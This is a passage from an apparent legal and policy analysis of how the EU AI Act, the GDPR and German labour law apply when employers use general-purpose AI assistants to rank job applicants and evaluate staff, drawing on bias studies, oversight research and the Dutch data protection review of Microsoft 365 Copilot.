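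The wording of the Act supports the Commission less well. The definition of intended purpose refers to the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has set out, and a maker that never mentions recruitment has not specified it. Paragraph 12 relies partly on whether high-risk uses are "reasonably foreseeable", which is the test for misuse, not purpose. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that are not classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. Under paragraph 12, they exist only if the maker has taken care to exclude a whole list of uses. A court could well find that this goes too far, even though the maker is the party best placed to do the work.

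The terms of the leading assistants do not settle the matter. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, has a similar rule about automated decisions without human supervision. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists CV screening as a high-risk use and, where the output reaches consumers, sets conditions that include review by a qualified professional.

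All of these versions allow use in recruitment on condition that a person is involved, but the Commission considers a person's involvement irrelevant to whether a use is on the high-risk list. If paragraph 12 remains, such a clause will not keep an assistant out of the high-risk category. To keep its assistant out, a maker would have to exclude the listed uses clearly in all its materials, and a single product page showing a recruiter comparing candidates could undo the exclusion. Makers revise these terms often, so employers will need to read the version in force when the rules start to apply.

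| Situation after 2 December 2027 | What the assistant's maker owes | What the logistics company owes |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sells the assistant for every purpose, and paragraph 12 stands | All the duties of a provider | The duties of a deployer |
| The maker clearly excludes high-risk uses, and the company adopts ranking anyway | Nothing for this use, not even help | The duties of a provider and a deployer |
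| The maker clearly excludes high-risk uses, and one recruiter breaks a company rule | Nothing for this use | Unsettled; possibly no high-risk duties |
| The maker excludes nothing, and a court rejects paragraph 12 | Help for the company, if the company has become the provider | The duties of a provider and a deployer, if it has adopted the ranking |

The same request can therefore cost the company very little or more than it could reasonably afford, depending on Commission guidelines that are not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised the final guidelines by the end of the year. They do not seem to have been published yet.

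Different authorities may also have to decide whether an assistant is high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises an assistant when the same company or group built both the assistant and the underlying model, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise other systems and ordinary deployers. The AI Office could decide that an assistant is not high-risk as sold, and a German authority could then have to decide whether the logistics company has made it high-risk.

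### What the maker has to hand over

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 may be entitled to help from the first provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the amendment, this includes, where relevant, providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. The amendment also made breaches of the article punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

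This would be valuable for a ranking tool. If the maker's own tests had shown that the model tends to prefer whichever CV comes first, the maker would have to tell the company. But the amendment sets no deadline and does not specify who pays, and a customer with a few hundred licences would be asking a very large company for closely guarded documents.

The maker has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Read together with paragraph 12, this exception leaves very little for a customer of a general-purpose assistant. If the maker has clearly excluded high-risk uses, a customer who ignores this becomes the provider and gets no help. If the maker has not excluded them, the assistant was already high-risk, so the customer does not become the provider by changing its purpose and does not need Article 25(2). The duty remains useful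 for products with a narrow purpose, such as a translation program whose maker never thought of recruitment, and it would also remain useful if a court rejected paragraph 12.

Article 25(4) might offer another route to the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs. It requires the provider to agree on these in writing with any third party that supplies an AI system or model used in the high-risk system, and it has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. But a maker can reply that it never supplied its product for a hiring system, and an authority seems unlikely to force it to sign a contract for a use it had prohibited.

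The exception is fair to a maker that really has stayed out of recruitment, since it should not have to support everything its customers do against its instructions. But it also gives makers an incentive to rule out high-risk uses in writing. One clear sentence, repeated in every document, would spare a maker both the provider's duties and the duty to help, and the maker would lose only the customers who wanted the assistant for those uses.

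### Assistants already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

According to the amendment's preamble, once a maker has lawfully sold one copy of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. This matters most for specialised recruitment software. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking product in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could sell it for years to new customers, whose applicants would have none of the protection the Act was supposed to give them.

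A general-purpose assistant is much less likely to keep the exemption, because its maker replaces the underlying model several times a year. The preamble of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an assistant that never had a conformity assessment. Still, a new menu or a faster server should not count as significant, while a new model probably should, since it can rank the same 200 CVs differently. A maker might argue that regular model updates were always part of the product's design. If a court accepted this, an assistant launched in 2023 might never come under the high-risk rules, however much it had changed.

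On the more likely reading, the exemption ends with the first new model after 2 December 2027, perhaps within weeks. The exemption covers all operators, including deployers, so the logistics company's own duties would begin on the day the maker changed the model. The company has no influence on that date and might not notice it, so it would be wiser to treat 2 December 2027 as the start date whatever the maker does.

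The exemption might even cover a company that has made itself the provider, if it put its ranking procedure into service before the deadline and left it unchanged. That would reward employers who start ranking applicants early. But a new model from the maker would probably end the exemption in this case too.

### How language models rank CVs

This would matter less if assistants ranked people fairly. They should be compared with recruiters, who also have a poor record. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented applications to employers in Boston and Chicago and randomly gave the CVs names that sounded white or Black. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more replies.

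*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested language models that measure how well one text matches another. The study compared more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, varying only the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%.

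Later studies of the models behind office assistants found a different pattern of bias. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. That is a small effect for any one applicant, but an employer that screens thousands of people a year would repeat it across all of them.

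In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) came closer to the recruiter's request by asking models to choose between candidates. He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. The gender difference almost disappeared when they rated each CV separately. Most models also tended to pick the candidate listed first in the prompt, doing so in nearly two-thirds of comparisons.

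A simple instruction not to discriminate may not prevent bias when an assistant ranks applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions worked in simplified tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic detail, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates. Asking an assistant for the best ten of 200 applicants is the kind of selective request that brought out this bias.

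Applicants now use assistants too, which creates an advantage unrelated to race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models prefer CVs they wrote to CVs of comparable quality written by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs.

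These studies disagree about which applicants are disadvantaged. Women did badly in the 2024 tests and well in the later ones, and the results depend on the model, the wording and whether the model scores applicants individually or against each other. An employer therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for the assistant its staff use, especially after an update. The experiments mostly used American names and categories and models that their makers have since replaced, and none resembles a German haulier ranking 200 real applications.

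The order effect may be the most worrying one for the logistics company. Anti-discrimination law does not forbid a preference for the first CV in the pile, and New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software, which compare results by sex and ethnic group, would not be designed to catch it. If the pattern seen in pairs also holds for a long list, an applicant whose CV was near the end could lose a job only because of its position. The recruiter would not find out, because she reads only the ten CVs the assistant gave her.

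She can test for this in an afternoon. She takes an old vacancy, shuffles the CVs, asks for the best ten again, and repeats this several times. Then she swaps men's names with women's and German names with Turkish ones, and compares the lists. The amended Act allows employers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find bias, but only if invented or anonymised data would not be enough. Here invented names should be enough. The Act does not oblige the company, as a deployer, to run such a test. If the ten names change whenever the order does, the shortlist is partly arbitrary, and the company can go back to having people read the applications.

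## Evaluating and monitoring staff: high-risk duties and human oversight

Every January, the logistics company's head of dispatch reviews her 14 dispatchers, and this year she must also recommend one for promotion to team leader. The assistant has access to her mailbox, the team's chats and the planning system. She asks it to list what each dispatcher achieved last year, score each one from 1 to 10 for communication, and draft the recommendation. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, gives nearly identical requests as examples of managers relying too much on an assistant.

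Using an AI assistant to evaluate or monitor staff is a high-risk use under Annex III. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the annex's employment entry covers tools that assess performance or support promotion decisions. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to meet the duties in Article 26, as well as those of a provider if it has made the assistant high-risk itself. Data protection law, German labour law and the Act's ban on inferring emotions already apply.

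### Article 26 on a January afternoon

Article 26 first requires the company to take measures to follow the provider's instructions for use. For a high-risk system, these must cover its purpose, its accuracy, the data it needs, known risks and how people should oversee it. A manager using specialised appraisal software might learn from them that scores are unreliable for anyone who joined less than three months ago. General assistants come with a different kind of document. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft publishes an "application card", which replaced an earlier transparency note in February 2026, to help customers understand how the technology works and which choices affect its behaviour. The card is useful to an IT department, but it describes the whole product and is a poor guide to how accurately Copilot scores dispatchers.

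A maker whose assistant counts as high-risk will have to either write instructions for using it to evaluate staff or exclude that use. If the maker excludes it, an employer following the instructions would not ask the assistant to score staff.

The company must also assign people to oversee the system, with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14, which binds providers, shows what these people need to be able to do. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), they must understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The head of dispatch is the obvious choice because she knows the work best, but she asked for the scores to save time and would save none if she re-examined each one.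 It would be safer if someone in the personnel department also checked a sample and had the power to reject the whole set.

Employers may find it harder to give overseers authority than training. If the managing director has decided that the scores go straight into the bonus formula, a department head who can only add a comment is not exercising oversight.

The person overseeing an assistant can easily override it by ignoring the answer or closing the window, but the assistant gives her much less help in noticing that a score is wrong. She can ask it for reasons, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a "fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims". She would learn more by asking for the messages behind each score and reading them.

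Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Here the company controls nearly all the input data, and they are poorly suited to the purpose. The manager's mailbox holds only the messages that reached her, so a dispatcher who settles problems by telephone leaves far fewer traces than one who copies her in on everything. *Generative AI on Wall Street* makes the same point about office work in general, and adds that contributions to a team's culture may leave no written trace. A communication score based on written German may also disadvantage dispatchers who learned the language as adults, which could amount to indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

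To meet this duty, the manager would use the same period and the same sources for everyone, leave out private messages and sick notes, and add evidence that does not depend on writing, such as records of on-time deliveries. Even then, the evidence may be unequal, because an assistant connected to a mailbox usually retrieves only some of the messages, and the manager cannot easily tell which ones it left out.

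The company must monitor how the system performs in use. If it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. If part-time staff, most of them women, get lower scores in every department because they send fewer messages, that may breach their fundamental rights. The company may then have to report its own appraisals to the authority.

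Nobody will discover this from separate chats in individual managers' accounts. Fourteen dispatchers are too few for reliable statistics, so the personnel department would have to collect scores from the whole company and compare them by sex, working hours and age. That would create a new central file about staff, which raises data protection problems. The company also has a reason not to make this comparison, because its duty to suspend use of the system and report the problem begins only when it has grounds for concern.

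Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Business versions of the main assistants keep records, so a general product supplies much of what the company needs for this duty. The default settings may still fall short. Microsoft extended the default retention of its standard audit log from 90 to 180 days in 2023, which is still slightly less than six months. Six months is also too short for yearly reviews. A dispatcher who misses the promotion in January and learns in September how her manager chose would find the log deleted. The company should keep the logs at least until the next review, although data protection law also limits how long it may keep them.

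Before the first use, the company has to inform the affected workers and their representatives. This is probably the biggest change for the head of dispatch, because she can no longer decide on her own to have the assistant score her team. The assistant has no setting that reminds her of this, so the company needs a rule that managers ask the personnel department first. Article 26(11) separately requires the company to tell anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions. This also protects freelance drivers, whom the duty to inform "workers" may not cover. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. One well-written notice can meet both duties.

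The notice may change how people work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes an online experiment that paid people to write captions for images. About one in five of those whose work an AI assessed used outside tools, compared with about one in ten of those whose work a person assessed, an increase of 9.7 percentage points (93.3%). Dispatchers who know about the scoring may likewise let an assistant polish their messages, and the score would then partly measure who uses AI most. This is a reason to doubt the score, but it does not justify withholding the notice.

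### Emotions in voices and in text

Suppose the head of dispatch also asks the assistant which dispatchers sounded frustrated in last month's meetings. Depending on how the assistant works out its answer, this could violate one of the Act's bans, which carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban on inferring emotions at work, in Article 5(1)(f), to inferences from biometric data, which are data about the body or behaviour such as facial expressions, tone of voice or typing rhythm. The article does not mention biometric data, but the Commission relied on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and the preamble's explanation of the ban, both of which require such data. On this reading, the ban covers an assistant that infers frustration from a recording of a dispatcher's voice,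 but not one that infers it from a transcript of her words. A court could read the article more broadly, though the preamble makes this unlikely.

Office assistants have already done this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) explains that Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, analysed participants' words to "infer emotions, make evaluations, discuss personal traits". Customers could block this for chosen groups of users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reported in March that Microsoft was extending the block to everyone, apparently because its principles for responsible AI rule out evaluating workers' performance. Copilot now politely declines to say which participant made the most positive contribution. This protects staff more reliably than a company policy, which a manager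 could forget. But the change applies to meeting chats in Teams, and a manager could still paste a transcript into another assistant.

The reasons for the ban apply to text almost as well as to voices. According to the preamble, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, the systems are unreliable, and workers are in a weak position towards their employers. Using a transcript solves none of these problems. However, people control their words better than their faces, and a ban on inferring emotions from text might catch a clerk who asks whether her own letter sounds rude. The clerk's case is a good reason to exempt people's own drafts, but it does not justify letting managers analyse their staff. Even outside the ban, such an analysis is high-risk if the manager uses it to monitor or evaluate people, and German employers may need the works council's agreement.

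### When the score becomes the decision

The GDPR already limits how far the company can rely on the scores. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused promotion or bonus is probably significant enough to qualify, but a score in a file that nobody uses probably isn't.

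In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to defend many employers' assumption that a manager's signature takes them outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case, a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, since the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

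In the logistics company, the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision, so there is even less reason to separate the two. If the managing director gives a bonus to everyone with a 7 or more, the score is in substance the decision, whoever signs the list. The score is not the decision if the head of dispatch reads the messages, speaks to her dispatchers and changes several scores. Comparing the logs with the final reviews would show how often she departs from the assistant's scores. If she has not changed one in three years, she will find it hard to show that she made the decisions herself.

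An employer whose decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR can rely on an exception only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so their consent is weak, and automated scoring is hard to call necessary when managers have long written reviews without it. In practice, a person at the company has to genuinely make the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that Article 22 seems to require a person in every decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, and argues that well-organised monitoring may protect people better than a person who takes part in each case. For staff appraisals, the company needs both monitoring and a human decision, since monitoring alone would not satisfy the GDPR.

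In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The company could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It would have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

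Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The two laws compare as follows for a dispatcher who misses the promotion.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| In practice since | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
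| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including those that draw strongly on a score | Those based on the output of an Annex III system, even if a manager decides |
| Effect on her | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What she can demand | An explanation of how the company used her data, a review by a person, and a chance to contest the result | An explanation only |

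Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values in a society of algorithms, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right takes precedence. For staff appraisals, Article 86 seems likely to matter more. Most employers will keep a manager in the decision, partly to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, and a dispatcher whose manager actually made the decision can rely only on Article 86 for this kind of explanation.

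The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, points out that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A dispatcher who learns that the assistant scored her written German has a first piece of evidence for a discrimination claim. If she shows facts that suggest discrimination, German equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none.

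A true explanation is hard to give because the head of dispatch does not know why the model produced a 6. If she asks the assistant, it will generate a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the score. She could instead remove the customer complaints from the material and ask for the score again, which is close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. She would need to do this several times, because an assistant can give different answers to the same question. If the score varies between 5 and 8 on identical data, an accurate explanation would be that it meant very little.

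### The works council

German law already gives the dispatchers' elected representatives more power than the AI Act does. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce and use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long treated equipment as covered if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that logs who asked what and when probably meets this test even if nobody has used it to score dispatchers. If the employer and works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. If the employer bypasses the works council, the council can ask a court to stop the equipment's use.

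Section 94 also requires the works council's consent to general principles for appraising staff. A standard prompt with fixed criteria that every department head uses probably contains such principles. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system can consult an expert at the employer's expense. Article 26(7) of the AI Act only entitles the works council to be told. However, under Article 2(11), collective agreements can also give workers better protection (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

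Microsoft met this resistance when it introduced Copilot to its own staff. Its German works council at first opposed the technology, partly because some of Copilot's answers could be read as evaluations of individual employees. A "tolerance phase", as the company calls it, then began in Germany. Microsoft probably plays down the conflict in this account of its own product, but the case still suggests that a works council can identify the problem with staff evaluation before any regulator does.

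In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in their browsers with private accounts. The employer had published guidelines that, among other things, told staff to disclose when AI had contributed to their work. The group works council asked for an interim order because it had not agreed to any of this. The court found that rules on how to use a tool concern the work itself, over which the council has no say. It also found that the employer was not monitoring staff through ChatGPT, because the employer had no access to the private accounts and could not learn who used them, when or for what. An existing agreement covered the records that the browser kept.

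The ruling was an urgent decision by a court of first instance, and it depended on staff using private accounts. The logistics company has bought an assistant, controls the accounts and can read the logs, so it should expect the opposite result. The ruling also gives employers an odd incentive to leave staff on private accounts. They can then avoid negotiating, but they lose control of their confidential data and of how people use the tool.

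These powers exist only where employees have elected a works council, and many smaller German firms have none. Dutch works councils have a comparable right of consent over systems for appraising and monitoring staff. In countries where representatives have only a right to information and consultation, the duties in Article 26 will add more to workers' existing protections.

### Whether people catch a biased recommendation

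Nearly every rule so far relies on a person to notice when the system is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and similar surveys draw on decades of research into whether people do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises how automation bias leads people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem that the tool did not flag. The head of dispatch could accept a score that is too low, or fail to notice that the list of achievements leaves out the dispatcher who rescued the Christmas deliveries by telephone.

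Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the first kind of error in hiring. They analysed data from 528 people, recruited online in the United States, who shortlisted applicants for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes in each round to read five CVs and choose three. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied how strongly these favoured one group. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, people chose white and other applicants at similar rates. With strongly biased recommendations for well-paid jobs, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions,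 and experience in hiring made no significant difference.

The four applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, which was a sensible way to choose under time pressure. The experiment therefore shows how easily human reviewers pass on an AI's bias, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would accept a clearly weaker candidate.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed. Some professionals decided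 alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI advice, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades clearly differed. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, the tendency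 to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The professionals deferred to AI less than the participants in the other experiment, possibly because they had money at stake and were judging applicants who really differed. In both experiments, the AI's bias still affected the final choices. Neither tested a manager who has worked for years with the people she is judging. Her knowledge could make her a better overseer, or it could lead her to accept scores that match her existing opinion. The Commission's researchers found some support for the second possibility, because professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own.

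### What helps an overseer

*Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that people over-rely on AI advice less when they make their own decision before seeing it. The head of dispatch would therefore write her own assessment of each dispatcher before asking for the assistant's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions that a compulsory check of this kind takes time, can become a formality, and can make people stick to a mistaken first view. Time matters most here, because a manager who has already written 14 assessments may see little need for the assistant.

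Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance on AI. In the same review, they sometimes increased it, and reduced it mainly where checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking is easy in this sense when the AI lists achievements with links to the original messages, but not when it writes a paragraph on why someone deserves a 6.

Practice may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also describes child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. Such experts can draw on information about the case that the algorithm lacks, which is perhaps the best argument for making the head of dispatch the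 overseer.

Wilson and colleagues tried a different remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious links between groups and qualities and that some companies use in bias training. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this evidence does not justify buying such a test.

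The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. The researchers recommend written rules for overriding, reviews of overrides, and regular checks on the outcomes for different groups. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

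*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives three conditions for effective oversight: errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and she must be able to do something about them. Errors in staff scores are hard to detect. A reviewer can search a database to check whether a cited court judgment exists, but no record could show that a dispatcher's communication deserved a 7 instead of a 6.

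### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds two problems. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. As a result, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials and vendors can point to the human reviewer instead of dealing with the flaws. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then have a say before the agency went ahead.

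The criticism concerns governments, but it fits the logistics company well. The company could name the head of dispatch as overseer, train her, file the certificate and go on using whatever scores the assistant produced. If a dispatcher complained, the company would answer that a competent person had reviewed the score. Article 26 does not require the company to check whether she ever catches a mistake.

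The Act partly meets this criticism because it also requires the provider of a high-risk system to test the data for bias and show that the system is accurate. The Commission's experiment suggests that these duties matter more than oversight, since the fair AI removed a gender bias that the professionals showed without it. Managers who decide without AI are not impartial either. Article 26 also requires more than the experiments gave their participants, who had a few minutes per choice, no training and nobody to consult. An overseer with real authority and enough time might do better, but nobody has tested that under the Act.

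But companies use an assistant for reviews to save time, so most overseers will not get enough of it. The argument about providers also fails for an assistant whose maker never tested it on staff appraisals. Green's demand for evidence before use is therefore strongest in this case. The Parliament Magazine's article likewise calls for compulsory oversight tests. A department of 14 people cannot run a meaningful test, but the assistant's maker could if the law clearly made it responsible.

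An easier improvement is to stop asking for the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on it. The list of achievements is also imperfect, but the manager can check it against the messages it cites, and each dispatcher can read it and add what is missing.

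Having to explain a decision may also help managers resist automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A manager who knows that a dispatcher can demand an explanation of a decision's main elements under Article 86 has a reason to work them out before she signs the review.

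## Assessing an assistant before use: the Dutch review of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The head of dispatch finds out how the assistant fails by using it on her own staff. An organisation can also look for weaknesses before anyone gets an account, and EU law sometimes requires this. The GDPR has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since 2018. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Nobody has had to complete a FRIA under the Act yet. However, an unusually thorough Dutch DPIA of an office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is public.

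### When a company owes a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the logistics company rather than Microsoft. It applies whatever the assistant's risk tier under the AI Act. An assistant that only summarises and drafts may still need a DPIA if it can search every mailbox in the company. Using one to rank applicants or score dispatchers almost certainly requires a DPIA.

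The DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. The company must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate it must seek the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can forbid it. The company does not have to publish the DPIA.

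A data protection impact assessment has to cover how staff will use the assistant, which only the company knows. It also has to cover what the product does in the background, such as which data it sends to the maker and how long the maker keeps them, and a customer can't find this out from the settings menu.

### How the Dutch tested Copilot

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, deals with suppliers on its members' behalf. SLM Rijk, a team in the Ministry of Justice, does the same for central government with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In May 2024, Eindhoven University of Technology and twenty other institutions started a pilot of Copilot under SURF's coordination. Fifty employees took part in Eindhoven, according to *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor.

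SURF then assessed the product with Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. The assessment covered employees and adult students because Microsoft does not offer the paid education licence to minors, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Only the paid version can search an institution's own files and mail.

The consultants tested Copilot themselves instead of relying on Microsoft's documentation. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025), which describes the updated assessment, they used it on Windows, on Macs and in the browser, and intercepted the network traffic. They counted 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic reports that software sends its maker about how people use it. They also checked what Microsoft sent people who asked for a copy of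 their data, and found empty fields. Microsoft said it collected no data for those fields.

The consultants also tested Copilot's answers. When they asked about international data transfers, it suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all five, one of ten articles stored in the institution's document system. Most companies can't intercept and analyse network traffic, but any company could repeat this test in an hour with ten documents.

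### The verdict of December 2024

The 213-page public report found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. SLM Rijk's memo to government departments, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency about how it processed personal data. Individuals could not properly exercise their right to see their data. Organisations could not ensure that Copilot handled personal data accurately, and they knew too little about the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service.

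These findings mean that a customer could not establish what Microsoft was doing with the data, although the GDPR holds the customer responsible for it. The findings are not evidence that Microsoft misused anyone's data.

SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) explains that people in higher education need their institution's permission to use this version. Universities could therefore follow the advice simply by leaving it switched off.

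SLM Rijk concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. It allowed existing pilots to continue if they stayed manageable and had enough internal supervision. Keeping a pilot manageable meant, for example, avoiding a full roll-out, uses that the AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, and uses aimed at processing personal data. Staff in such a pilot could use Copilot to draft a policy paper but not to rank applicants.

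### What Microsoft changed and what it left to users

SLM Rijk wrote in the same memo that it had repeatedly invited Microsoft to propose measures and had suggested some itself, but had received no concrete commitment. The two sides agreed to talk from January 2025. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter that followed, in which Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, made promises with a deadline of 4 April 2025.

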